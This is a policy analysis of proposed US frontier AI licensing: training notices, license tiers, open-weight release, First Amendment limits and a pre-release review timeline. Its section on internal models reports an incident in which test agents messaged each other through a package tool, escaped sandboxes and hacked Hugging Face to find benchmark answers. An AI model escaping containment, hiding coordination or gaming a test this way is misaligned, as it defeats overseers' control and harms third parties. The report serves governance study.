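| January | Rents the chips | The cloud provider has reported the large rental and vetted the customer | Where the data center is and who owns it |
| February | Prepares the data and the code | The company has given notice that it will train a frontier model | Nothing more, unless the Office asks for a compliance report at this stage |
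| March to early May | Runs the main training | Possibly how the company is handling the four risks and security | Possibly that the company follows the standards |
| May and June | Trains the model further, while employees use it | The same | The same |
| July | Evaluates the model | The company is preparing for a license | Nothing certain about this model |
| August | Seeks to release the model | The evaluation and the license application | The evaluation results and the company's notice |

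Under the framework, officials would learn of the model about six months before they were asked to decide on its release. Under the bill, they might first learn of it in August, about three months after the main training run had produced weights that someone could steal. If a foreign company had rented the chips from abroad, the bill would also have required the cloud provider to check the company's identity in January, but to report the rental only if it looked like a security risk.

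### The case for acting before release

Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for starting oversight early. The group of 24 included researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, universities and think tanks. They compared a license to release a model to the approval a new drug needs before sale, but argued that such a license may not be enough on its own if the model could cause large-scale harm.

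One of their reasons was theft. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars at the time, while running one was vastly cheaper, so a thief could get most of the benefit for a small part of the cost. If a government reviews a model only when its developer applies to release it, the review does nothing about a copy stolen months earlier. Anderljung and colleagues pointed to Meta's LLaMA as an example of how quickly weights spread. Meta offered the weights only to researchers who applied, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. Because Meta had chosen to share the weights, the case is better evidence of how fast a leak spreads than of how easily an outsider can break in.

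They also observed that the line between development and release is blurry. Companies give unfinished models to employees and paid testers. They may also keep a model in-house and sell the inventions it produces, so the model could have large effects without reaching the public. A regulator that can watch development also learns sooner how the technology is changing and can adjust its rules.

The framework's early notice would also give officials time to prepare, which is probably its most practical benefit. Testing whether a model can help someone grow a pathogen takes biologists with security clearances, a secure place to work, and a good set of questions. If officials hear in February that a company plans a model twice the size of the threshold, they can have the team ready by August. Under the bill, they might not start recruiting until the 90-day review had begun.

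Anderljung and colleagues considered going further, with a license for development that might require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run. They compared it to the special certificates that experimental aircraft need before test flights in the United States, and to the federal program under which laboratories register before they handle certain dangerous pathogens and toxins. Neither the framework nor the bill requires a license to train a model.

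One objection to approving training runs in advance is that nobody knows what a model can do until the developer has trained it, a point that MIRI conceded in its letter to the senators. Anderljung and colleagues agreed in part. General performance tends to improve smoothly with more compute, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, so a company could forecast that its next model would be better overall without knowing whether it would be any good at designing toxins. This weakens the comparison with pathogens, because when a laboratory asks to keep anthrax, officials already know what it does. An official who had to approve a training run would have little to go on beyond its size and the company's record, and would probably end up either approving everything or stopping runs on a hunch.

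The objection is much weaker against a duty to give notice, because officials would not have to judge the model. They would need to know who was training it, where, on how many chips, and how the company was guarding the weights, all of which a developer can tell them in advance. If abilities appear without warning, officials have more reason to know which large runs are under way, so that someone can test each model as soon as it is ready for testing.

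Requiring notice also has drawbacks. A government file listing every major training run and its security arrangements would attract spies, and Commerce called the information it proposed to collect "extremely sensitive". Anderljung and colleagues suggested collecting only what is clearly necessary and letting few people see it. They also warned that rules made too early could become rigid and burden smaller companies. A one-page notice from the few companies that can afford a run of 10^26 operations would avoid most of these problems, and the sponsors lost a lot by dropping the notice requirement.

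### Models that never leave the company

The framework's license and the bill's evaluation both apply at release, so neither would stop a company from using a dangerous model internally indefinitely. MIRI had wanted tests during development partly for this reason.

In July 2026 a model of this kind caused serious harm. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark of how well AI systems can find and exploit software flaws. The models ran as agents, able to take many steps on their own, in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers that were supposed to have no internet access. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got out of the sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models and data, to look for the answers to the test.

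The main culprit was a research model that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release. Signs of trouble appeared long before the break-in:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents in Artifactory, a tool that supplies software packages to the sandboxes |
| May 26 | An agent reaches the internet by getting Artifactory to send a request on its behalf |
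| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using the improvised message board and the internet |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the evaluation |
| July 5–8 | After an outage, OpenAI rebuilds Artifactory, and agents get back online |
| July 11–13 | Agents break into Hugging Face and take passwords and keys from its systems |
| July 19–20 | OpenAI notices unusual activity on its own systems and connects it to the Hugging Face attack |

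By then the agents had run their own code on 41 Hugging Face servers and read 956 stored secrets inside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Axios also reported that Anthropic and Meta had since said their own models hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

If the research model took more than 10^26 operations to train, both texts could apply. Under the framework, OpenAI would have had to notify the oversight entity before training, at least weeks before the attack, and might also have had to report on its safeguards against cyber risks. The bill might not have applied, because its access test may exclude a model that only employees use.

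Notice alone probably would not have prevented the attack. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in late May and did not understand what it meant, and an official with only a form about chips and dates would hardly have done better. The notice would have mattered only if officials had also received test results during training.

Such tests would have had something to find. OpenAI later searched the records of a training run that contributed to the research model and found that agents had probed hidden files and network settings more often as the run went on. The training process had rewarded some of this because the agents completed their tasks. OpenAI used monitoring tools that it had improved after the attack, so it is uncertain how much a routine check in June would have caught. Still, this is the strongest evidence yet for MIRI's recommendation. An evaluation just before release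 would have missed the problem because the model was never going to be released.

The incident also complicates the recommendation, because the agents escaped while OpenAI was testing them for dangerous abilities with safeguards deliberately reduced. A law that requires more such tests, earlier in a model's life, will also have to set rules for containing the model during them. The framework's security standards address leaks and theft, and the bill's are meant to protect weights and other sensitive information. These standards might have made OpenAI's internal secrets harder to read, but their stated purpose does not include keeping a model from attacking someone else's computers. MIRI had come closer by asking for security measures against a model copying itself to another machine. That differs from what the agents did in July, but many of the same barriers would obstruct both.

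Neither text would require a developer to report an accident. In the United States, officials turned to letters and subpoenas. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on July 31 to request a briefing and complain that the company had apparently failed to detect the activity in real time. Alabama's attorney general sent a subpoena the following month. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, but the duty begins only when a company puts a model on the market, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* pointed out. The bill's access test could create the same gap. The sponsors could have closed much of it by applying the development duties to any model above the compute threshold, whoever uses it, and by requiring reports of serious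 accidents, which Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023.

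## The license before release and its tiers

Notice, safeguards and security standards would apply while a developer was building its model. The tiered license, the framework's strongest control, would come afterward. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley had already called for licensing AI in September 2023, and the heads of OpenAI and RAND had endorsed licenses in Senate testimony.

### The evaluation and the two examples

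AGORA's copy of the framework describes the licensing scheme in four sentences. The evaluation covers only whether the model has "sufficient safeguards" against the four listed risks.

The senators gave two examples of tiers. A low-risk model could get a license for open-source deployment, meaning anyone could download it, while a higher-risk model could get one for "deployment with vetted customers or limited public use". The senators did not explain either phrase. Vetted customers would presumably be organizations whose identity and purpose someone had checked, such as hospitals or security firms. Limited public use might mean a chatbot with some abilities switched off or a limited number of users.

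Officials would evaluate a model's safeguards but choose its tier by risk, which also depends on what the model can do and how it is released. A model with no useful information about weapons poses little risk even without safeguards. A model that could help a beginner make a nerve agent might also pose little risk while it ran on its developer's own computers behind good filters, but it would be very dangerous if people could download it and remove the filters. So officials would have to judge whether the safeguards were sufficient for a particular kind of release, instead of grading the model once, and this is probably what the senators meant.

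### What the senators left undefined

The framework does not specify how many tiers there would be or what would place a model in each. A model could presumably fail the evaluation altogether, but the framework does not describe refusing a license.

They also set no deadline, which matters a great deal when developers must wait for the government's approval. Congress has tried both allowing and forbidding the sale of a new medicine when the government does not respond, as Salvador (2024) recounts in *Certified Safe*, a detailed plan for licensing frontier AI. In 1937 a company sold a liquid form of a common strep drug after testing only its flavor, appearance and fragrance. It contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. Under the law that Congress passed the next year, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to stop a new drug, and otherwise the company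 could sell it. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, Congress required the agency to approve a drug before it could be sold and gave the agency 180 days to decide. The framework would follow the 1962 rule but without a time limit, so an understaffed office could hold up a model indefinitely without finding anything wrong with it.

It is also unclear who would run the tests. Developers would "undergo evaluation", which could mean that government scientists test the model or review the company's own results. The answer would affect how many experts the oversight entity had to hire and how far the public could trust its findings.

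Another gap concerns changes to a licensed model. Developers often update their models after release, and an update might only make a model better at refusing dangerous requests or might greatly improve its ability in chemistry. Requiring a new license for every change would force a company that discovered a flaw to wait for permission to fix it, but requiring none would let a company license a weak model and then improve it into a dangerous one.

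The senators did not provide for withdrawing a license, although a safeguard that worked in testing might fail a month after release. They also set no penalties for releasing a model without a license or to a wider audience than the license allowed. These omissions are normal in a two-page outline that invites comments, but most of a license's burden on developers, and most of the protection it would give, depends on the rules for withdrawal and penalties.

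### What a full licensing scheme contains

Salvador outlines a plan for approval regulation, under which a company may not sell a product, or in some cases develop it, until a regulator approves it based on experiments that demonstrate its safety. The plan follows the Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) procedure for certifying a new type of airplane. A hypothetical Federal AI Administration would have authority over models that will take more than 10^26 operations to train, the same threshold as in the framework. A developer would need the regulator's approval to move from each of five phases to the next.

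1. While planning a model, the developer reports how much compute it expects to use.
2. Before training, it applies for authorization. It describes the model's design, its data, its safety measures and the security of its data centers, and it predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
3. During training, officials compare test results with those predictions. They can pause the run if the model is improving much faster than the developer forecast. Meanwhile the two sides agree on a list of requirements for release and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets them.
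4. After training, the developer runs the experiments and argues that the model satisfies each requirement. Officials have full access to the model and repeat a sample of the experiments, preferably without revealing in advance which ones.
5. If the regulator approves, it issues a deployment card that lists the permitted uses, and any other use is illegal. Officials and the developer then test the model periodically, and the developer reports incidents. Inspectors can visit, and the regulator can suspend or revoke the approval or fine the company.

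Under the framework, developers would only give notice of training, without needing approval. The framework also omits nearly everything in the fourth and fifth phases of Salvador's plan, which is broader in scope because its requirements could cover bias and misinformation.

Under the plan, when a model fails a requirement, the developer can either change the model and repeat many of the tests or ask to release it to a narrower audience for which the requirement doesn't apply. Without tiers, the regulator would have to reject a model that was fine for 50 research hospitals but too risky for the public.

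The plan's weakest point is its requirements. Salvador wants them to be specific and testable, and quotes aviation rules to show how precise requirements can be. A twin-engine airplane must be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2 percent from a height of 400 feet on takeoff, and emergency lights must work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing. No one can yet write a comparable rule for how much help a chatbot may give someone who wants to grow a pathogen. Salvador acknowledges this and suggests that early requirements should lean toward general principles. That is sensible, but it gives officials more discretion and companies less idea of what will pass.

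Salvador also relies on the safety record of American airlines, which operated more than ten million flights a year and had two deaths from 2010 until the plan appeared in 2024. That figure leaves out the 346 people killed in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia, after the FAA had certified the plane. Approval is only as reliable as the regulator's understanding of the product, and engineers understand airplanes much better than anyone understands large AI models.

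The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, published another detailed scheme, a model bill, on April 9, 2024, a week before the senators' framework. *RTFB*, a blog post by thezvi (2024), goes through the bill clause by clause. The bill would sort AI systems into four levels of concern and require separate permits for hardware, training, possession of the weights and deployment. The two schemes fill the framework's gaps differently.

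| Gap in the framework | Salvador's plan | Center for AI Policy's model bill |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers | No fixed tiers; a card lists each model's permitted uses | Four levels of concern; each deployment permit covers a specific set of users |
| Criteria | A list of requirements for each model | Scores on a list of criteria, including the applicant's reputation |
| Deadline | A schedule negotiated with the developer | 60 days |
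| Who tests | The developer; officials watch and repeat a sample | Three randomly chosen judges review the application with help from technical evaluators |
| Updates | Notice to officials, who may require some tests again | A new permit for any substantial change to the model or its users |
| Withdrawal | Suspension or revocation | The President can suspend permits in an emergency |
| Penalties | Fines | Prison, with terms of 10 to 25 years for the gravest violations |

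thezvi supported the general idea but objected to scoring applicants on their reputation. A company could follow every rule and still lose its permit because officials didn't trust it or disliked its owner, and he gave Elon Musk as an example of someone they might refuse. The framework's single question offers better protection against this, provided that Congress also defines "sufficient".

### Three invented models

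Suppose three American companies have each trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and the oversight entity has adopted three tiers: vetted customers, limited public use and open release.

The first company removed detailed laboratory instructions from the text it used to train a general chatbot. Government testers retrain a copy so that it stops refusing requests, and find that even then it gives would-be weapon makers no more help than a library would. The company gets a license for open release.

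The second company's model is exceptionally good at finding flaws in software. It refuses to write attacks, and filters on the company's servers catch most attempts to trick it. The testers approve it for limited public use with the filters on. But security firms need the unfiltered version to find weaknesses in their clients' systems before criminals do, so the company also wants a license for vetted customers. This model needs two tiers, though the senators seem to have imagined only one for each model.

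The third company has built a model for designing proteins and viruses. Vaccine researchers are eager to use it, but a trained biologist could also use it to make a virus spread more easily. The company gets a license to offer the model to vetted laboratories, which may use it on the company's computers but may not download it. The officials must still decide who counts as vetted. Checking each of the 200 people in a department is much harder than checking a university's name, and a single malicious user might be enough to cause harm.

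If the second company then asks to publish its weights, the officials have to deny the request. The model and its refusals are unchanged, but the filters stay on the company's servers, and anyone who downloads the weights can train the refusals away.

That refusal is harder to justify if a foreign developer has already published an equally capable model. Attackers would use the foreign model, and American security firms would lose a useful tool. The framework's evaluation doesn't compare a model with those already available. The bill's evaluation does to some extent, because it measures a model's risk against what a person could do without access to a covered model.

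### Why open release is the hard case

Most licensing works partly because the government can pull a dangerous product from use. Inspectors recovered the remaining 234 gallons of a poisonous strep medicine in 1937, and in 2024 the FAA grounded Boeing 737-9 MAX planes until inspectors had checked them. A company that runs a model on its own servers can also switch it off or repair its filters. But nobody can recall model weights once thousands of people have copied them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, says open-weight models "come with no undo button". Officials licensing an open release would have to judge its risks correctly beforehand, including the risks from techniques for improving the model that nobody had yet invented.

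The other difficulty is that safeguards inside a model don't last once its weights are public, because further training can cheaply remove them. MIRI concluded from this that if a developer intends to publish the weights, evaluators should treat the model as though it had no safety training. Salvador applies the same idea to the experiments. Testers would use whatever methods the public would have, so they could retrain an open model to be as dangerous as possible before judging it.

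Under MIRI's rule, the framework's evaluation of an open model would give no credit for refusals, and filters would not be released with the weights. The model would therefore have to pass mostly by lacking dangerous abilities. A developer could leave hazardous material out of the training data or try unlearning, a set of methods for erasing particular knowledge from a finished model. Özcan and colleagues describe unlearning and other approaches, such as training a model to resist tampering and encrypting its parameters, but call them early-stage. They add that well-meaning users can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt it, and that standard tests often miss the damage.

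Terms of use that forbid misuse don't solve the problem either. Meta's terms prohibited military use of its open models, and Chinese developers allegedly used them for military purposes anyway.

The Center for AI Policy's own bill ran into this difficulty. thezvi concluded that an open model would fail five of the bill's eight considerations for a deployment permit. Its developer could not trace its use, keep it out of particular countries, prevent dangerous modifications, shut it down, or show that it would stay safe once others had changed it. The bill nevertheless instructed officials to weigh the benefits of openness and not to refuse permits automatically. thezvi found this incoherent, arguing that if a model is dangerous enough to need a permit, a serious regulator can't let its developer publish the weights.

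That conclusion is right for models with dangerous abilities that survive retraining, but it doesn't follow for all large models. His argument starts from models that the Center for AI Policy's bill had already classed as high-concern. The framework covers every general-purpose model above the threshold, including ones that turn out to be harmless, so an open tier serves a purpose.

### The case for openness

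Defenders of open models usually begin with the benefits. A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to a technology company, and a university can examine how the model works or adapt it to a language that large companies neglect. Some developers also believe outsiders who can study a model will find safety problems that internal testers miss.

Özcan and colleagues collected evidence on the value of open-source AI. Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 models for generating text, and in July 2025 five of the ten most downloaded were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old. GitHub, where programmers share code, had nearly 150,000 open projects on generative AI in 2024, about twice as many as the year before, and growing numbers of contributors came from Asia, Africa and Latin America. One econometric study projected that open-source software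 would contribute about 2.2 percent to national economies in the long run.

These figures are good evidence that people want open models, but they reveal little about the economic cost of withholding a few dangerous ones. The 2.2 percent estimate concerns ordinary software. Özcan and colleagues say they found little direct evidence on the economic value of advanced open models and inferred it from similar cases. Most of the 200,000 models on Hugging Face must be far too small for the framework to cover.

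The strongest argument against a strict open tier is that it may achieve little. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open models were between 5 and 22 months behind the best closed ones, depending on the task, and expected the gap to shrink. Several of the strongest open models come from China, where an American license would have little force. Refusing a license might therefore delay a dangerous ability by months while moving users from American open models to Chinese ones.

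A delay of several months can still be valuable if defenders use it. A software company, for example, can use the time to repair the flaws that a new model finds, before attackers have a model as good. Delay is less useful against a biological threat, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer. The delay also ends early if any developer anywhere publishes a comparable model. MIRI praised the senators' letter for stressing international coordination, but the framework itself contains nothing on the subject.

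### A middle tier for weights

Özcan and colleagues propose a tiered system for open-weight models that is more detailed than the framework's. Most models could stay fully open. If a model crossed a danger threshold but had clear scientific value, the developer would let only researchers whose credentials it had verified download the model. Biomedical databases such as the UK Biobank already share sensitive records this way. Other researchers could run experiments on the model in a sandbox without getting the weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any open tier, and Özcan and colleagues accept that most of the world might then have no access to them.

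The senators did not say whether a vetted customer could hold a model's weights. The biologists in the example above would probably want to, so that they could adapt the model to their own data without sharing it. But the weights are a file that one person can copy, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA showed. A verified-download tier would need much stronger security than Meta's, and one careless or angry researcher could still make the weights public. The sandbox is safer because its users never hold the file.

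Özcan and colleagues differ from the framework mainly on who would decide. They want government safety institutes to develop tests and danger thresholds, and developers to plan staged releases around them. They ask for enforceable standards but do not design a license. Several countries could adopt their proposal more easily than they could set up matching licensing offices, but a developer could also ignore it more easily than a license.

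### Restrictions that developers choose for themselves

Without a license, each company chooses its own tier, and companies have reached very different conclusions about models of similar ability. Anthropic, which does not publish its weights, warned that its Claude Opus 4 carried a potentially high risk of helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In May 2025, the month Opus 4 came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek updated R1, which anyone could download. According to Özcan and colleagues, R1 scored higher than Opus 4 on general benchmarks that July. This suggests that Anthropic's caution could not keep models of that general ability from being publicly available. General benchmarks don't measure knowledge of weapons, so the scores don't prove that R1 was equally dangerous.

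OpenAI planned to release an open-weight model in 2025, promised to test it first against its internal safety rules, and then delayed the release over safety concerns. This was close to what a licensing office would have required, but OpenAI wrote the rules, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Meta released its Llama 4 models without publishing an assessment against its own safety rules, which did not commit it to doing so.

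A company can also keep a model entirely to itself, as OpenAI did with the research model behind the Hugging Face attack. A release license would never apply to such a model.

A company can tighten its voluntary limits overnight, while a regulator might take months to change a rule. But a careful company may lose customers to less careful rivals. A license would apply the same standard to every company within the government's reach.

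### Whether a license would violate the First Amendment

The main constitutional objection is that a license is a prior restraint, a government rule that stops speech before publication rather than punishing it afterward. American courts are especially suspicious of such rules. Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the Center for AI Policy's bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". In quoting this comment, thezvi dismissed it as crying wolf.

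Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, consider the objection more carefully. Scher works at MIRI, and both want the government to be able to restrict dangerous AI, so they have a reason to be optimistic that a license would survive in court. They still advise lawmakers to assume that the First Amendment will apply.

The objection depends on whether releasing a model counts as speech. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged a rule that required him to get a government license before publishing an encryption program. A federal district court held that software could be speech. The appeals court did not extend that protection to object code, the version of a program that only machines read, and its ruling is not binding precedent. Mark and Scher argue that weights probably get no protection because they resemble object code, since engineers don't discuss trillions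 of numbers one by one. Training programs are probably protected because people write and read them. The text that a model produces is harder to classify, because people may be using the model to express themselves and their readers have a right to receive speech.

If a court did find that the license restricted speech, Mark and Scher think the court would treat it as an administrative prior restraint, like a parade permit. Courts allow such restraints if the law sets clear standards for approval, requires a prompt decision, provides for court review, and makes the government justify a refusal. The framework as written has none of these safeguards. Congress could add all four without changing the basic design, and a deadline for decisions, at least, would improve the license even if no one sued.

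The burden on the government is the most awkward of these. Under approval regulation, the company must show that its product is safe, while the First Amendment rule would require the government to justify a refusal. The two are compatible if the developer must supply test results but officials must defend a refusal in court with their own evidence. They would conflict if officials could refuse simply because the developer had failed to convince them.

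Courts also distinguish between rules that restrict speech because of its subject and rules that only regulate how or when people speak. Limiting a model because it can write instructions for a bioweapon looks like a restriction based on subject. A judge might therefore apply strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, which requires a compelling government interest and a narrowly tailored rule. Courts have accepted preventing terrorism as a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let the government stop an organization from training designated terrorist groups even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent.

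The framework's focus on a single question about four risks helps it meet the narrow tailoring requirement. Its compute threshold weakens its case, because a rule can fail by leaving out too much of the problem it is meant to address. A lawyer for xAI could ask why Grok 4 needed a license when Kimi K2.5, with about the same capability score, did not. The government could answer that the Supreme Court doesn't require perfect tailoring, and that courts have upheld limits on software because of what the software does, including limits on files for making untraceable guns. A license limited to weapons risks would probably survive if it had the four safeguards, but no court has ruled on anything quite like it.

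### Due process and the speed of rulemaking

The Constitution also forbids the government to take away someone's liberty or property without a fair procedure. Mark and Scher call this concern "negligible" for licensing, though they advise lawmakers to define what a developer is entitled to and when the entitlement begins. That advice matters most for withdrawing a license, a step the senators left out. Courts generally protect an existing license more strongly than an application for one. A company with millions of users on a licensed model would normally be entitled to hear the government's reasons and answer them before losing its license, although in an emergency officials can often act first and hold the hearing soon afterward.

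A more practical objection is that an agency can't write rules as fast as the technology changes. For a major rule, Mark and Scher list up to 90 days of review by the White House budget office, usually 30 to 60 days of public comment, and up to another 90 days of review:

90 + 60 + 90 = 240 days, or about eight months

This leaves out the time officials need to draft the rule and answer comments, and the comment period for a complex rule may last 180 days. MIRI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability also halves every eight months. If officials began revising a test when a new model appeared, companies might be able to match that model with half the compute before the revision took effect.

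The Paperwork Reduction Act separately requires an agency to get approval before it sends the same questions to ten or more people or companies. Mark and Scher say this approval takes 208 days, but their total omits the final 60-day review, and the steps they list add up to 268 days. Some of that time could overlap with the rest of the process.

Congress could shorten this process by exempting the licensing office from the budget office's review, the comment period and the paperwork law, as Mark and Scher recommend. Agencies can also skip public comment for military matters or for "good cause", and a 2012 government survey found that about a third of federal rules came out without advance notice. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, a district court blocked the federal mask mandate on public transportation partly because it found that the agency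 had used the exception improperly.

Faster procedures also carry a legal risk. A license needs clear standards to survive a First Amendment challenge, and standards are not very clear if officials can rewrite them every few weeks without consulting anyone. Aviation regulation offers a partial solution. When the FAA certified the Airbus A380, it kept its general rules and added 32 special conditions for that airplane. A licensing office could likewise add conditions for a model with an unusual ability and keep its general standards stable enough for other companies to plan around.

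Congress would also have to state the office's powers clearly. Since *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court has required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 judges stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. If Congress copied the framework's four sentences into a statute, a company might argue that the statute did not clearly authorize the office to forbid open release.

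### Objections that would also reach a prohibition order

The bill would replace the license with a power to prohibit a particular release, and most of these objections would still apply. An order that forbids a company to publish its weights is still a prior restraint. It would be easier to defend than a license because developers would no longer all have to wait for a slow official's permission. But it would also be more open to challenge, because it singles out one developer and one model, while a license applies the same procedure to everyone. A court order against a newspaper singles out its target in the same way, and judges treat those orders most harshly.

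The Supreme Court set the standard for such orders in 1971, when it let the *New York Times* publish the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. To block publication, the government had to show that it would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage". A federal judge blocked a magazine article about the design of the hydrogen bomb in 1979, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. If a court applied that standard to an open-weight release, the government could easily argue that the damage would be irreparable, since nobody can recall the weights. But it would struggle to prove that the damage was direct and immediate, because someone would still have to use the model to build a weapon. The Office would have a stronger case if a court treated its order like a refused license. A court is more likely to do so if the order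 follows published criteria and the developer can appeal quickly.

Due process would apply at least as strongly to a prohibition as to a license, because a prohibition would take away something the developer was otherwise free to do. The Office would also need to write rules for its evaluation. Slow rulemaking under a license would mostly hurt developers, who would have to wait, but under a power to prohibit, it could leave officials without a sound basis for stopping a dangerous release.

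## The bill's review before release

The bill replaces the license with a review that could end in a ban on release. The head of the Office, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for Artificial Intelligence Safety, would make the decision. Senator Maggie Hassan's office compared the procedure to CFIUS's reviews of foreign investment. The bill borrows from the CFIUS statute, in places almost word for word, but leaves out several of the powers that CFIUS relies on.

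### The take-home test

The U.S. Senate's printed version of the bill gives the Under Secretary one year from enactment to design the evaluation. The evaluation must assess whether a model can produce outputs that raise the five listed risks above a baseline. Developers must also be able to use it to examine some features of the model, including its weights and the kinds of data used in training.

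The sponsors aptly call the review a "take-home test," since the government writes the questions and the company answers them on its own computers with its own staff. The company keeps the weights, which removes one opportunity for theft, and the people who built the model probably know best how to get good answers out of it. Drug regulation works similarly, with companies running the clinical trials and the FDA judging the data, but the FDA can also inspect the hospitals where the trials took place. The bill lets the Under Secretary ask a developer for additional materials during a review, but it has no clause about inspecting the tests or running the model.

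The one-year deadline is tight. Commerce would have 180 days to set up the Office, which could leave about 185 days for the evaluation, the scoring guides and the regulations that put them into effect. Mark and Scher counted 240 days for a major rule, which would already be too long. The bill ties the duty to evaluate to those regulations, so if the Office ran late, companies could presumably keep releasing models until officials finished them.

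### Baseline risk

The bill defines baseline risk as a person's ability to create one of the listed threats without access to a covered model. It makes sense to count only the risk a model adds to this baseline, since a chatbot that repeats a paragraph from a library book hasn't made anyone more dangerous.

The definition leaves the hardest choices to the Under Secretary. Suppose the Office recruits 200 people with no laboratory training and asks each of them to plan a biological attack on paper. Half may use only the internet, and the other half may also use the new model. Specialists who don't know which group wrote which plan judge 6 plans workable from the internet-only group and 15 from the group with the model. The Office then repeats the exercise with 200 biology graduates and gets 50 workable plans without the model and 56 with it.

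| Group | Workable plans per 100 without the model | With the model | Added plans | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 6 | 15 | 9 | 2.5 |
| Biology graduates | 50 | 56 | 6 | 1.1 |

The model looks alarming for the untrained group but nearly harmless for the graduates, where a gap of 6 in 100 could easily be chance. Yet a graduate with a workable plan is probably much more likely to carry it out than an untrained person with one. The bill refers only to "a person" and doesn't specify how skilled that person is, how far above the baseline a model may go, or whether officials should judge by the number of added plans or by the ratio.

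Another difficulty is that the person may use anything except covered models, so the baseline includes weaker AI models along with libraries and search engines. Epoch AI puts GPT-5's training compute below the threshold, so a person using GPT-5 would still count as having no access to a covered model. The baseline would therefore rise whenever an uncovered model improved, and officials would have to measure it again, but the bill sets no schedule for that. If the Office kept using an old baseline, new models would look more dangerous than they were.

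Covered models never count towards the baseline, even after thousands of people have downloaded one. Suppose a company publishes the weights of a covered model that gives real help with toxins, and a year later a rival finishes an equally capable model. The evaluation would compare the rival's model with a world in which the first one didn't exist. The Under Secretary might then prohibit the rival's model, though that would protect hardly anyone. Without this rule, however, each developer could defend its model by pointing to the previous one, and the risk would gradually rise. A better rule would add a covered model to the baseline once anyone can download it, and exclude models that a developer can still switch off.

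### From results to a verdict

The Under Secretary would also write standardized rubrics (scoring guides) and send them to Congress within the same year. A rubric for cyber risk might run from "no better than free hacking tools" to "finds and exploits unknown flaws without help", with a cutoff somewhere in between. Standard rubrics protect developers because two companies with the same results should get the same verdict, even if officials dislike one of them.

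The tests don't quite match one another, however. Only the evaluation measures an increase over the baseline. The rubrics assess whether the model has "sufficient safeguards" against dangerous outputs, and the legal ground for a prohibition is that the model poses "insufficiently mitigated" risks to national security. If a developer removed everything about pathogens from a model's training data and then added no filters, the model would add nothing to what a person could already do, but a literal-minded reviewer could fail it for having no safeguards. A sensible Under Secretary would count the model's lack of knowledge as a safeguard. Congress could have removed the doubt by mentioning the baseline in the ground for prohibition as well.

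### Notice, review and prohibition

After the evaluation, the developer would send the Under Secretary a written notice of the findings. The model would not have to pass. A developer whose own results showed a large increase in biological risk would meet its duty by submitting them, and could lawfully release the model if the Office did nothing.

The Under Secretary "may" then open a review. This discretion would let a small office ignore minor updates and assign its biologists to models that worry them. In a review, the Under Secretary would score the developer's results against the rubrics, decide on that basis whether the developer had done enough to prevent dangerous outputs, and check that it had followed the rest of the law. Other agencies would contribute experts. The review would have to end within 90 days of the Under Secretary accepting the notice, and the developer would have to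 receive the result within five days after that.

The bill doesn't require anyone to notify the developer if the Under Secretary decides against a review. A company that hears nothing can't tell whether officials were satisfied with its results or haven't read them yet, so a careful company might needlessly wait the full 90 days. A one-line letter declining to review would fix this.

The Office can prohibit a model's release only if it finds that the risk from one of the five threats is insufficiently mitigated, and it must promptly notify the developer. Breaking another rule is not grounds for prohibition. If a company protected its weights badly but its model had good filters, the Office could probably fine the company but not block the model.

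The Under Secretary must explain every prohibition and may add technical feedback. The developer can then request a re-review, which the Under Secretary must carry out within 90 days and ahead of other work. It can also appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, who has 90 days to confirm or change the decision. The Secretary is the Under Secretary's superior and answers to the same President, so an appeal is more likely to correct a mistake than overturn a political decision. The bill neither provides for a lawsuit nor rules one out, and a developer could probably still challenge a final order in federal court under ordinary administrative law.

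### One model through the calendar

The American company from the earlier example trained a general chatbot with 2 × 10^26 operations and finished its evaluation in July. Suppose the Office accepts its notice after a week and then takes every day the bill allows. The reviewers find that untrained people plan a biological attack much better with the model than without it, and that the company's filters miss many dangerous questions when users rephrase them.

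| Date | Event | Days since the notice |
|---|---|---|
| August 3 | The company sends its notice and results | 0 |
| August 10 | The Under Secretary accepts the notice, and the 90 days begin | 7 |
| November 7 | Last day to complete the review | 96 |
| November 12 | Last day to notify the company; the Under Secretary prohibits release and explains why | 101 |
| December 12 | The company has rebuilt its filters and requests a re-review | 131 |
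| March 11 | Last day to complete the re-review | 220 |
| March 16 | Last day to notify the company; the prohibition stands | 225 |
| March 20 | The company appeals to the Secretary of Commerce | 229 |
| June 18 | Last day for the Secretary to decide | 319 |

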